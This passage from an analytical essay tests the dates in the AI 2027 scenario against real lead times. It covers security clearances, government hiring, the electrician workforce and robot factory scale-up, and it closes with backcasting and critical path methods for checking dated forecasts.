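The AI Futures Project has since reconsidered the order of events, writing on August 5, 2026 that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and then extend it into an international agreement. According to Hamamoto, the group offered four options: a temporary pause on improving frontier models; a minimum share of computing power for outside customers and for open safety research; a limit on which models may automate AI research, for example only those at least nine months old; and a maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors. The group argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

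Kokotajlo proposed a simpler version to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. He estimated that the leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and suggested cutting that to around 10%. In November the AI Futures Project proposed that companies disclose, in a verifiable way, how they divide their computing power, and called this a promising first step towards slowing down. California brought a disclosure rule into force within a year, and the federal government could begin collecting the information on computing power under the Defense Production Act while Congress debates the rest.

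The new order also means the slowest work has to happen earlier. If the authority is already in law, a president who takes office in January 2029 could announce a pause and enforce it the same week, much as Wilson took control of the railroads within a week of announcing it. If the law granting that authority has an 18-month start-up, Congress has to pass it by July 2027.

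## Security clearances and hiring within months

The easiest staffing claim to check in *AI 2027* is the clearance clause in OpenBrain's defence contract, because the US government publishes how long clearances take. The clause, which dates from May 2027, requires anyone working on the company's models to get a security clearance within two months. Officials expedite the clearances, and most employees get theirs in time.

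### How the government grants a clearance

A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. The two main levels are Secret and Top Secret. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations.

An employee of a private company cannot simply apply. As DCSA's *FAQs* explain, the person must work for a company that is itself cleared, or have accepted a job there, and the job must require classified access. The process then has four steps:

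- **Initiation.** The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints, and the company's security officer submits the file.
- **Interim decision.** DCSA reviews the questionnaire and some records, and may grant temporary access while the investigation goes on.
- **Investigation.** Investigators check records and, for Top Secret, interview the applicant and people who know them.
- **Adjudication.** An official weighs the findings and grants or refuses the final clearance.

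Contractor employees now wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. The Top Secret total consists of 20 days for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication.

The government-wide figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives averages of 148 days for Top Secret clearances and 85 for Secret in early 2026. The contractor figures are a better guide to OpenBrain because the government-wide averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases and, as ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out, include a very large number of military recruits.

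If the clause takes effect on May 1, 2027, the two months end on June 30. Counting back from there:

| Lead time | Days | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, contractors, all cases | 243 | October 30, 2026 |
| Secret, contractors, all cases | 197 | December 15, 2026 |
| Top Secret level, government-wide, fastest 90% | 148 | February 2, 2027 |
| Secret level, government-wide, fastest 90% | 85 | April 6, 2027 |
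| Government target, Top Secret level | 75 | April 16, 2027 |
| Government target, Secret level | 40 | May 21, 2027 |

An employee who applied for Top Secret on May 1 and waited the average time would get a final clearance on December 30, 2027, the month the scenario reaches superintelligence. OpenBrain might start earlier, because the White House tightens the contract in February. Applications sent on March 1 would have 121 days, still too few at either contractor speed.

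Older official clearance times are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate, and that much of the data published for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Officials told GAO they had corrected the method for data from the 2025 fiscal year onwards.

### Enough investigators, but a long queue

Justin Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, testified that there were about 142,800 Top Secret-level and 426,400 Secret-level investigations in the 2025 fiscal year (*Overbaugh Written Statement*, 2026). At that rate, DCSA completes about 23,500 Top Secret-level and 70,100 Secret-level investigations in 60 days.

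OpenBrain has about 3,000 people in early 2026 and would probably have more by 2027. Tetley (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. Some of the scenario's security measures also apply to trailing companies, so the table includes three companies of that size.

| People to clear | Share of 60 days' Top Secret investigations | Share of 60 days' Secret investigations |
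|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (OpenBrain in early 2026) | 13% | 4% |
| 8,000 (OpenAI's plan) | 34% | 11% |
| 24,000 (three such companies) | 102% | 34% |

DCSA could handle OpenBrain alone if it moved other applicants further back in the queue. Three large companies would take up all its Top Secret capacity for two months.

DCSA's queue of pending cases fell from 725,000 in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026. It has since grown. A chart in the Performance Accountability Council's main progress report shows 121,000 cases in the spring quarter, while the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the total above 152,000. DCSA does about a million investigations of all kinds a year, not counting quick criminal-record checks, so the queue is six to eight weeks of work.

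Much of the adjudication time is probably also spent waiting in a queue. The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam is a National Security Problem* reports that DCSA made 668,000 adjudicative decisions in one year. At that rate, 3,000 decisions would take less than two days. An order to put OpenBrain first could save months, but investigators would still have to arrange the interviews and wait for records.

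### Letting people in before the checks finish

Governments have cleared people faster by accepting more risk. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered the Army to clear the physicist Robert Oppenheimer without delay, regardless of the information its security officers had on him. Oppenheimer had already been directing the Los Alamos laboratory for months. The project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a physicist the British had vouched for, and he passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

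The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did something similar when it had one year from November 2001 to replace private airport screeners with federal employees. It hired more than 50,000, let many start before their background checks were complete, and later dismissed about 1,200 over problems such as criminal records. Those checks were less thorough than a clearance investigation. The agency still has trouble with early access. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports that TSA failed to enforce its screening rules at about 20 airports, where some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices.

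An interim clearance is the routine shortcut for defence contractors. According to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*, the agency considers every applicant from a cleared contractor for one and decides as the investigation begins. In 2012 the decision usually took five days, according to an archived government page, *Interim Clearances for Industrial Personnel Clearance Applicants*.

Preliminary determinations, which let people start work after partial checks, took an average of 11 days at the Secret level and 24 days at the Top Secret level in spring 2026. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start before the final decision, though it has data from only some agencies. People who start early do not always get access to classified material, so interim clearances may take longer than these averages.

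The two-month deadline can be met with about a month to spare if the Pentagon accepts interim clearances, but not if it insists on final Top Secret clearances, because there is no published precedent for granting anything close to thousands of those in 60 days.

Interim clearances would do less than full ones to stop espionage, the reason for the requirement. Officials grant them based mainly on a questionnaire, fingerprints and existing records, and a careful spy could pass all three checks. The scenario realistically has one last spy still sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing after the clearances arrive. Officials catch the spy only in August, by wiretapping employees.

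### Researchers who are not citizens

Faster processing would not help employees who are ineligible. DCSA gives clearances to non-US citizens only in rare circumstances. In the scenario, some non-Americans lose their roles, along with people who have suspect political views or sympathise with AI safety.

"Some" may be an understatement. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many may have become citizens since, but a strict citizenship rule would still exclude a large part of a real company's research staff.

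In *AI 2027* the loss is "only somewhat costly" because AI already does most of the work. The scenario's figures support this, since removing all the human researchers in June 2027 would slow research by 50%. If the slowdown is proportional to the number of researchers lost, losing a third of them would slow research by about 17%. The slowdown would be larger if the best researchers were among those excluded, because they are the ones who still contribute.

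### Officials who understand AI

The scenario needs far fewer people on the government's side. Military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team in February, and other officials join the Oversight Committee in October.

Ordinary recruitment would be too slow for the committee. Federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, set a target of 80 days in its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*. The *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025) proposes to reach the target through faster background checks, talent pools and lists of qualified candidates that agencies can share. Even GAO took 103 days to fill its most important kinds of job, according to its inspector general's office (GAO OIG).

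If the whistleblower's leak comes on October 1, 2027, an agency that opens a post the same day would fill it on December 20 if it met the hiring target, or on January 10, 2028 if it took the 2024 average time. Either date is too late for a committee that meets in October.

The government also has fewer people to draw on. Nearly 378,000 federal employees left in 2025, while agencies hired about 127,000, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Waits for security clearances also slow rebuilding. The cybersecurity agency CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026).

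Britain's AI Safety Institute is a good precedent for building a technical team quickly. When its first chair arrived in June 2023, the department responsible for it employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff, and it later passed 100. The founders had the prime minister's support, a budget of £100 million and permission to pay far more than normal civil service salaries.

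The American institute started more slowly. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, then named a director in February 2024 and a head of AI safety in April. The institute signed its first agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that August, ten months after the announcement. In 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials in the scenario do not have to repeat these steps, because the institute already exists when OpenBrain shows it Agent-2.

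Moving people who already work for the government is much quicker. In January 1988 the Defense Department created the On-Site Inspection Agency to check Soviet compliance with the treaty on medium-range missiles. Its inspectors were at work in the Soviet Union by July, largely because the agency drew its staff from the armed forces. The staffing in *AI 2027* fits its timeline if officials are transferred this way. *Plan A* needs many more people to inspect datacenters in 2029, and the British institute took almost a year to reach 30.

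### Electricians and line workers

The datacenter and power claims depend on a different workforce. An American electrician normally trains through an apprenticeship of four or five years, mostly on the job. A power-line worker's apprenticeship takes about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years. Epoch AI left worker training out of its lead-time estimates. Adding it gives these dates:

| Trade | Training | Latest start for December 2027 | Latest start for December 2030 |
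|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 4 to 5 years | December 2022 to December 2023 | December 2025 to December 2026 |
| Power-line worker | 3.5 years | June 2024 | June 2027 |

These dates are generous in one way, because a worker who qualifies on the day of the deadline has no time left to build anything as a qualified worker. But apprentices work under supervision while they learn, so they add some labour almost from the start.

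Builders in 2027 will have to rely mostly on people who are already in the trade. About 6,000 workers were building roughly 1.2 GW at OpenAI's Abilene site in 2025, or 5,000 per gigawatt. At that ratio, the 17 GW of new American capacity the scenario needs in 2027 would take 85,000 workers. If a third of them are electricians, that is about 28,000, or 3 to 4% of the country's roughly 820,000 electricians. Sites due in 2028 will need workers at the same time, which could double the number needed.

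The electricians needed are a manageable share of the national workforce. An owner who pays enough can hire them away from housing and office construction, much as AI companies outbid phone makers for wafers. Getting thousands of them to one remote site at once is harder. Power line work is also harder to staff, because the country has far fewer line workers than electricians and utilities need them for storm repairs too.

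The evidence for a construction labour shortage in 2026 is mixed. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated in January that the industry needed 349,000 additional workers in 2026, down from 439,000 a year earlier. Its model covers all construction, so it could miss a growing shortage in the trades that datacenters use most. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Oracle had moved some of OpenAI's datacenters from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle denied any delay to the sites its contracts required. Labour shortages are a good reason to keep the 2027 datacenter claims at *tight*, but not to say that they break.

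### Work that AI can take over

People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI will reduce the need for staff. This is convincing for OpenBrain's programmers, whose work AI does first, and partly true for paperwork. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes a DCSA official who describes using AI for many tiny decisions and then passing the result to a person. Robles (2026), in *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*, reports a similar effort in federal recruitment.

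A person still makes the final decision on a clearance. DCSA promises in its strategic plan that "people will own every trust decision". Even if AI made initiation and investigation instant, adjudicating a contractor's Top Secret case would still take 126 days, twice the time OpenBrain's staff have. AI could shorten adjudication by preparing the files, but only if officials were willing to approve them with little further reading. Officials overseeing OpenBrain also need people who can check the answers if they rely on the company's own AI to judge its safety.

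Construction workers are the hardest for AI to replace before 2028. AI can already help with designs and schedules, but people still have to pull the cable. Once a superintelligence directs workers through their glasses, as it does in the scenario's 2028, a beginner might do work that now takes years to learn. Licensing rules could then become the limit. Texas, where OpenAI is building at Abilene, requires 8,000 hours of supervised work for a journeyman electrician's licence, so faster training wouldn't produce licensed electricians any sooner unless the state changed or waived that rule.

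## A million robots a month by the end of 2028

*AI 2027* has the superintelligence spend 2028 building factories. In the race ending, America and China each set up special economic zones, where the government waives red tape and AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who lost their jobs to AI work there. Most of the new capacity goes into building more factories, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. This robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it can still buy from the rest of the economy.

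The story introduces the zones in its account of mid-2028, which leaves about six months to reach the target. But the superintelligence exists from December 2027, so OpenBrain could start buying factories in January and have twelve months. The robot programme is faster in the other ending, in which people slow down. There, both countries announce zones in February 2028 and expect to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year, which is harder to meet than the December date.

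### What counts as a robot

The difficulty of building a million robots a month depends heavily on the kind of robot. In the slowdown ending, *AI 2027* counts general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised factory equipment together, and many of these robots cannot move around. The race ending does not define "robot".

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, in 2025. If these count, world production passed a million robots a month some time ago.

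Industrial robots are mostly programmable arms. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, according to *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) had forecast over 700,000 installations a year by 2028, or about 58,000 a month.

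Humanoid robot shipments are growing much faster, from a tiny base. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026). Other counts for the same six months range from 19,100 to over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). A Chinese industry body puts China's shipments alone above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

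| Type | Latest output | Per month | Increase needed to reach a million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids (Gasgoo) | 25,000 in half a year | 4,200 | 240-fold |
| Humanoids (Tao and Zhang) | 40,000 in half a year | 6,700 | 150-fold |
| Professional service robots (IFR) | 250,000 in 2025 | 21,000 | 48-fold |
| Industrial robots (IFR) | 600,000 in 2025 | 50,000 | 20-fold |
| Drones (Denain and Rivière) | 16 million in 2025 | 1.3 million | none |

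AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, had built 20,000 robots in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The zones would make that many in about 15 hours.

The scenario's zones need robots that can do factory and construction work, so humanoids and industrial robots are the fairest comparison. If humanoid output kept growing more than fivefold a year, it would reach a little under 400,000 a month in December 2028. Denain and Rivière doubt that growth will stay that fast, because most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. They expect output of about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, or 17,000 a month. Reaching a million a month by the end of 2028 would then take a 60-fold increase in twelve months. If the rush began only in mid-2028, output would have to double about every five weeks.

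Wartime industries grew much more slowly than that. Denain and Rivière's fastest case is American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, whose output grew 4.65-fold a year. At that rate, a 60-fold increase would take two years and eight months, until August 2030.

### Willow Run

*AI 2027* cites the car companies that switched to making planes and tanks in the 1940s as a precedent. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the most famous example, Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which was making a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it.

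Ford broke ground in April 1941 and finished its first complete B-24 bomber in September 1942, but it had made only 56 by the end of that year. It reached one an hour in the spring of 1944, about 35 months after breaking ground. Roughly half of that time came after the first plane was finished. Ford struggled to find and house enough workers, and the Army kept changing the design.

Willow Run was a new factory on farmland, not a conversion. Another company had already designed the B-24 and was building it, which gave Ford an advantage the zones would lack. Chrysler's tank plant near Detroit, also new, was faster. Chrysler broke ground in September 1940, had its first tanks the following April, and made nearly 900 a month by December 1942.

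Modern factories go up faster. Denain and Rivière find that Tesla went from groundbreaking to trial production in Shanghai in eight months, and that Ford took eight to ten months to convert a Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles. But a finished factory still takes time to reach full production. Tesla delivered its first Model 3 in July 2017 and planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of that year, but it didn't reach that rate until almost a year after the first delivery.

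Counting back from the end of December 2028:

| Step | Lead time | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|
| New factory in China, to first output | 6 to 9 months | March to June 2028 |
| Converted American car plant, to first output | 6 to 10 months | February to June 2028 |
| New factory in the West, to first output | 2 years or more | December 2026 or earlier |
| Chrysler's tank plant, to peak output | 27 months | September 2026 |
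| Willow Run, to a bomber an hour | 35 months | January 2026 |

Only the first two rows leave any chance of starting after superintelligence arrives, and neither includes the climb to full output.

### What a permit waiver leaves

A zone without red tape would remove planning approval, environmental review and most of the waiting for inspections. Congress did something similar in 2005, when it let the homeland security secretary waive any law that would delay building barriers on the border. A waiver takes effect when the government publishes it, and courts can hear almost no challenges to it. If Congress passed a similar law for these zones, officials could exempt one in days.

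The waiver would help most with new factories in the West, which take at least 15 months longer than new factories in China. Some of that gap exists because China has more experienced builders and nearby suppliers, which an American waiver cannot change. Converted plants would gain little, because they already have their buildings, most of their permits and a power supply. An empty zone may have to wait years for a grid connection.

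The first million robots would come largely from converted plants. Alexander expects the superintelligence to start with existing car factories in ordinary cities, perhaps with tiny zones covering a few blocks of Detroit, and to move to large zones in the next stage. The permit waiver therefore has little effect on whether the December 2028 target is met, which is much more likely to depend on the supply of parts.

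A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière calculate how many humanoids the world's entire current output of each component could supply. A million humanoids a month is 12 million a year:

| Component | Humanoids a year at today's output | Increase needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
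| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.6-fold |

These figures assume that nobody else buys the parts, but makers of industrial robot arms need many of the same reducers. Bearings, cameras and batteries are not an obstacle. The world already makes tens of billions of bearings a year, for example.

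Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Making a million robots a month by the end of 2028 would require an increase near the top of that range two years sooner. Reducer makers would first need machines that grind gears to within micrometres, and the small industry that builds those machines would also have to grow. American machine-tool makers raised their output more than sixfold between 1939 and 1942, with the government pushing them throughout.

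Most robot motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. When China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets in April 2025, Ford ran short and had to close a Chicago plant for about a week in May. In the scenario, the American zones exist to out-build China's military, but they would depend on China for a part in nearly every robot.

New suppliers also take time to approve. A car maker normally tests sample parts, inspects the supplier's production line and runs durability tests before it buys in volume. A government can waive its own safety rules, but durability tests would still be needed, because the quickest way to find out whether a gearbox fails after a few hundred hours is to run it.

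A mixed fleet would ease the shortages. If only a tenth of the million robots were humanoids, the humanoids would need 2.4 times today's reducer supply instead of 24 times. The rest would have to be simpler machines such as carts, drones and fixed equipment.

### The case for an industrial explosion

The argument for a million robots a month starts with the small share of the world's factory capacity needed to make them. *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd's essay on the site of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares robots and cars by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If converted car plants were half as efficient at making robots, they could make nearly a billion a year. On that basis, a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, would take about 1.4% of the world's car plants.

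An estimate based on floor space is much higher. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 vehicles of a car plant. At that rate, 12 million robots a year would need about 15% of the world's car plants, slightly more than the whole American industry. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it relies on a robot maker's production target, which is far above its factory's current output. But buying 15%, split between America and China, is still plausible. Alexander noted in 2025 that OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined.

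Demand probably would not limit production either. Todd estimates that making a thousand times as many robots would cut their cost about tenfold, since costs in many industries fall by around 20% each time output doubles. A robot that could do a person's job for under a dollar an hour would sell in very large numbers.

Robots can then help build more robots. In their conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill call the resulting growth an industrial explosion and divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories copy themselves without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that AI researchers can run short of chips, whereas a robot economy could in principle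 make all its own inputs, including chips and more robots.

The doubling time is based partly on a calculation in *AI 2027* about Tesla's Shanghai factory, which makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. *AI 2027* estimates the factory's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. Scaling up to the factory's 4.5 million square feet gives about 590,000 tons, so the factory makes its own weight in cars in under five months. *AI 2027* argues that if the factory made parts for another factory instead, a robot economy run by superintelligence might copy itself in less than a year.

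But the Shanghai plant assembles its output from steel, aluminium, glass and battery cells that other plants produced. A copying economy would have to copy those plants too, along with the mines, smelters and machine-tool makers that supply them. Measuring by weight also counts a ton of concrete floor the same as a ton of gear grinder, although the grinder is far harder to make.

The figure for a whole economy is slower. Rich countries have buildings and equipment worth about three years of output. If such a country reinvested everything it made, its capital would take a little over two years to double. Doubling in one year would require equipment that produces about 70% of its own value annually, roughly twice as much as now. Many factories stand idle at night, so running them around the clock might achieve this, but the machines would wear out sooner. A commenter in the LessWrong thread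 *How quickly could robots scale up* points out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times the American average, and would probably need two new engines.

Another reader of the thread thinks small robots could copy themselves every five weeks, because small machines work faster. Nobody has built a robot that can copy itself, so neither five weeks nor one year has a precedent, though one year is similar to the time people already take to build and equip a single factory.

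*AI 2027* notes, however, that trade with the human economy matters most at the beginning, when the robot economy can take over existing factories and parts. Reaching a million robots a month in the first year therefore depends on converting those factories, not on robots copying themselves, and growth can slow to one doubling a year afterwards.

### How much faster the planner would have to be

Past lead times all come from factories with human managers, so they cannot by themselves refute a claim about superintelligent planners. They can show how much those planners would have to shorten them.

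At human speed, three years is a reasonable estimate for the whole job. Willow Run took 35 months, and Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible three years after a surge in demand. Their estimate leaves out both superintelligent direction and robots that build robots. Dividing three years by a speed-up gives the date when output reaches a million a month:

| Speed-up over human managers | Work starts January 2028 | Work starts July 2028 |
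|---|---|---|
| None | End of 2030 | Mid-2031 |
| 2 times | Mid-2029 | End of 2029 |
| 3 times | End of 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 5 times | August 2028 | February 2029 |
| 6 times | Mid-2028 | End of 2028 |
| 10 times | April 2028 | October 2028 |

*AI 2027* assumes a fivefold speed-up, which a footnote calls a reasonable but very uncertain guess. Alexander describes the claim as doing in one year what 1940s bureaucrats did in three, and admits he is sceptical. Todd guesses a speed-up of 2 to 10 times.

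People have achieved speed-ups this large by cutting unnecessary steps. xAI built Colossus about six times as fast as it had been told to expect, but it installed equipment that suppliers already knew how to make. A new robot needs new parts as well as a new assembly line.

Amdahl's law applies here as it does to AI research. A three-year job can be finished in six months only if the steps that planning cannot shorten take less than six months in total. A superintelligence could avoid many of Willow Run's problems by freezing the design early, training each worker through a headset and ordering every part on the right day, but it could not make an existing gear grinder cut 24 times as many gears. It might design a robot that needs fewer gears, with wheels instead of legs and simple grippers instead of hands. Denain and Rivière note that better software has often made up for simple hardware.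 This is probably the most promising way to meet the date, but it would make the robots less like general-purpose workers.

Some forecasters expect this to take far longer. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* estimates 10 to 20 years from the first fully capable humanoid to 100 million or more of them. In May 2026, IFR also ruled out mass adoption of humanoids as all-purpose factory helpers in the near and medium term. Both forecasts are good guides if ordinary engineers develop the robots, though IFR's members mostly sell the conventional robots that humanoids would replace. Neither covers the case where a superintelligence designs them with government backing.

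If the million includes drones and simple wheeled machines, the claim *fits*. For robots that can do factory and construction work, it *breaks* at any speed that people have achieved. A superintelligence that started in January 2028 and made the whole process three times as fast would just reach the target. If it waited for the zones in mid-2028, it would need to make the process six times as fast. The sixfold speedup is much harder to believe, because even a perfect plan would leave only six months to make the machines that make the parts.

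Preparation before 2028 could lower both requirements. The slowdown ending assumes Tesla and other companies will have built large robot fleets and factories by 2027. If humanoid makers reach several hundred thousand robots a year by then, and reducer makers have already ordered the machines needed for ten times their present output, the superintelligence would start much closer to its target.

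## Backcasting and other ways to test a dated story

For factories to make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, gearbox makers would have to order new machines well before 2028, and *AI 2027* never mentions such orders. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario in a way that makes gaps like this easy to miss.

### Writing the story forwards

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next. The first period ran to mid-2025. They weren't aiming for a particular ending, and they threw the draft away and started again many times before they had a version they found plausible. After the race ending, they wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

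About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the story. In a tabletop exercise, participants play company leaders, governments and sometimes the AIs, and respond to each other's moves.

This method requires every event to have a cause in the previous period, so the writers can't jump to the conclusion they want. Kokotajlo's similar 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up well. The exercises also show how people might react to events, which trend lines can't do.

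But a step can follow naturally from the one before it and still come too late. In the Tianwan case, China's leader commits to the AI race and the datacenter follows, which is a believable order. A reader notices the late start only by counting back from the datacenter's date.

Writers can add an earlier start when they redraft, but only if somebody notices that one is missing. A tabletop exercise may not help, because its players decide to build things without having to supply parts such as gearboxes.

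### Starting from the end

Backcasting starts from a stated future outcome and works back through the steps it requires. It grew out of arguments about energy in the 1970s. Forecasters extended existing trends and concluded that rich countries would need many more large fossil and nuclear plants. The American physicist Amory Lovins instead imagined a society that used little energy, most of it renewable, and asked how to get there. He called this "backwards-looking analysis", and in 1982 the Canadian researcher John Robinson named it energy backcasting.

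Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years in any area of human activity. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, list his steps, which one can illustrate with a country that wants to stop burning coal by 2050:

1. Determine the objectives of the study, here to find out whether and how the country could do without coal.
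2. Specify goals, constraints and targets, such as no coal by 2050 and no power cuts on the way.
3. Describe the present system, including every coal plant and what it supplies.
4. Specify the outside factors that the study takes as given, such as population growth.
5. Develop scenarios that connect the future system with the present one.
6. Analyse their impacts on jobs, prices and the environment, and revise any scenario that is physically inconsistent or does too much harm.

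In his 1996 paper *Essence of Backcasting*, the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued that forecasts based on dominant trends are unlikely to produce solutions that break those trends. He therefore saw backcasting as suited to complex, lasting problems that call for major change, especially when the trends are part of the problem and there is enough time to develop real alternatives. Dreborg also thought that people's sense of what is reasonable could stand in the way of change.

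Kishita and colleagues found 753 papers on backcasting published up to 2022. The fields they describe include energy, transport, food, water and cities, where people usually agree on a goal such as lower emissions but disagree about how to reach it.

### From a plan to a test

Kishita and colleagues sort scenarios by whether they describe what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. Backcasting produces the third kind. It suits *Plan A* well because *Plan A* recommends its outcome and calls on governments to bring it about. *AI 2027* is a forecast, and few people want its race ending, so using backcasting to test it means adapting the method.

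Backcasting needs little adaptation to test a dated story. Robinson wanted it to show how feasible different futures were and what each would involve, not to produce blueprints. He thought it could also help people avoid futures they did not want.

Testing a forecast differs from planning in two ways. Planners who find that a path is impossible look for another or relax the goal, whereas a tester who finds no possible path has an objection to the forecast. The forecast also covers a much shorter period. Over 50 years a country can replace almost all its power plants, but most of the datacenters that will run in a year's time are already under construction.

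Backcasting also gives less guidance on the backward step than its name suggests. In some versions, "backcasting" means the whole process, and there is no separate step for working backwards. Others include the step but give few instructions for doing it. In Quist's version, participants ask what has to change, how, and who has to do it. Those are good questions for a dated story too, but the answers don't include durations.

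Optimism bias can also persist when people work backwards, as New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns in its guide to backcasting. Someone who wants the datacenter to open in 2027 may write down a build time that allows it. Other fields have tools for checking the order of steps, estimating realistic durations and finding contradictions.

### The critical path method

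Engineers at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method in the late 1950s to schedule construction and maintenance. For each step, the planner lists how long it takes and which other steps must finish first.

Working forwards from the start date gives the earliest date each step can begin, and working backwards from the deadline gives the latest. The gap between the two dates is that step's slack, and the steps with the least slack form the critical path.

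Suppose a robot factory has to reach full output by the end of December 2028, and nobody can start work before January 2028. The durations are invented:

| Step | Months | Must wait for | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build gear-grinding machines | 9 | – | January 2028 | July 2027 | −6 months |
| Make gearboxes | 4 | Grinding machines | October 2028 | April 2028 | −6 months |
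| Convert a car plant | 8 | – | January 2028 | December 2027 | −1 month |
| Assemble robots and reach full output | 5 | Gearboxes, car plant | February 2029 | August 2028 | −6 months |

The factory will be six months late. The backward calculation shows that somebody has to order the grinding machines by July 2027, before the superintelligence exists. A writer who thought only about converting the car plant would expect a delay of one month, and might decide that a superintelligent manager could easily make it up.

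The method can't find a step that nobody listed, and it doesn't check the durations the planner enters. If the planner assumes four months for the grinding machines instead of nine, the gearboxes are ready when the car plant is, and most of the delay disappears.

### Durations from past projects

People usually estimate how long a project will take by studying the project itself, breaking it into parts and adding up the time for each. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues called this the inside view. Planners who take the outside view set most of the details aside and look at how long similar projects took. Those who take only the inside view tend to leave no time for delays they cannot foresee, though most projects have some.

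Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects comparable past projects, works out how far their results differed from their plans, and adjusts the new plan to match.

Planners applied reference class forecasting to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. They had estimated a basic cost of £255 million, or £320 million with an allowance for surprises. Half of the past rail projects on record had overrun their basic estimate by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. So the line needed a budget of about £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

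The same procedure works for time. If a developer promises a datacenter in 18 months, and half of its past projects took up to 20% longer than planned while four-fifths took up to 50% longer, the forecast is a 50% chance of finishing within about 22 months and an 80% chance within 27 months.

The result depends on which projects are in the reference class. A forecaster who looks only at finished power plants will miss most of the proposals, because developers withdraw most of the capacity that joins the American grid queue. The forecast of Chinese lithography has too small a reference class, since it contains only one company, ASML.

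### Contradictions between parts of a story

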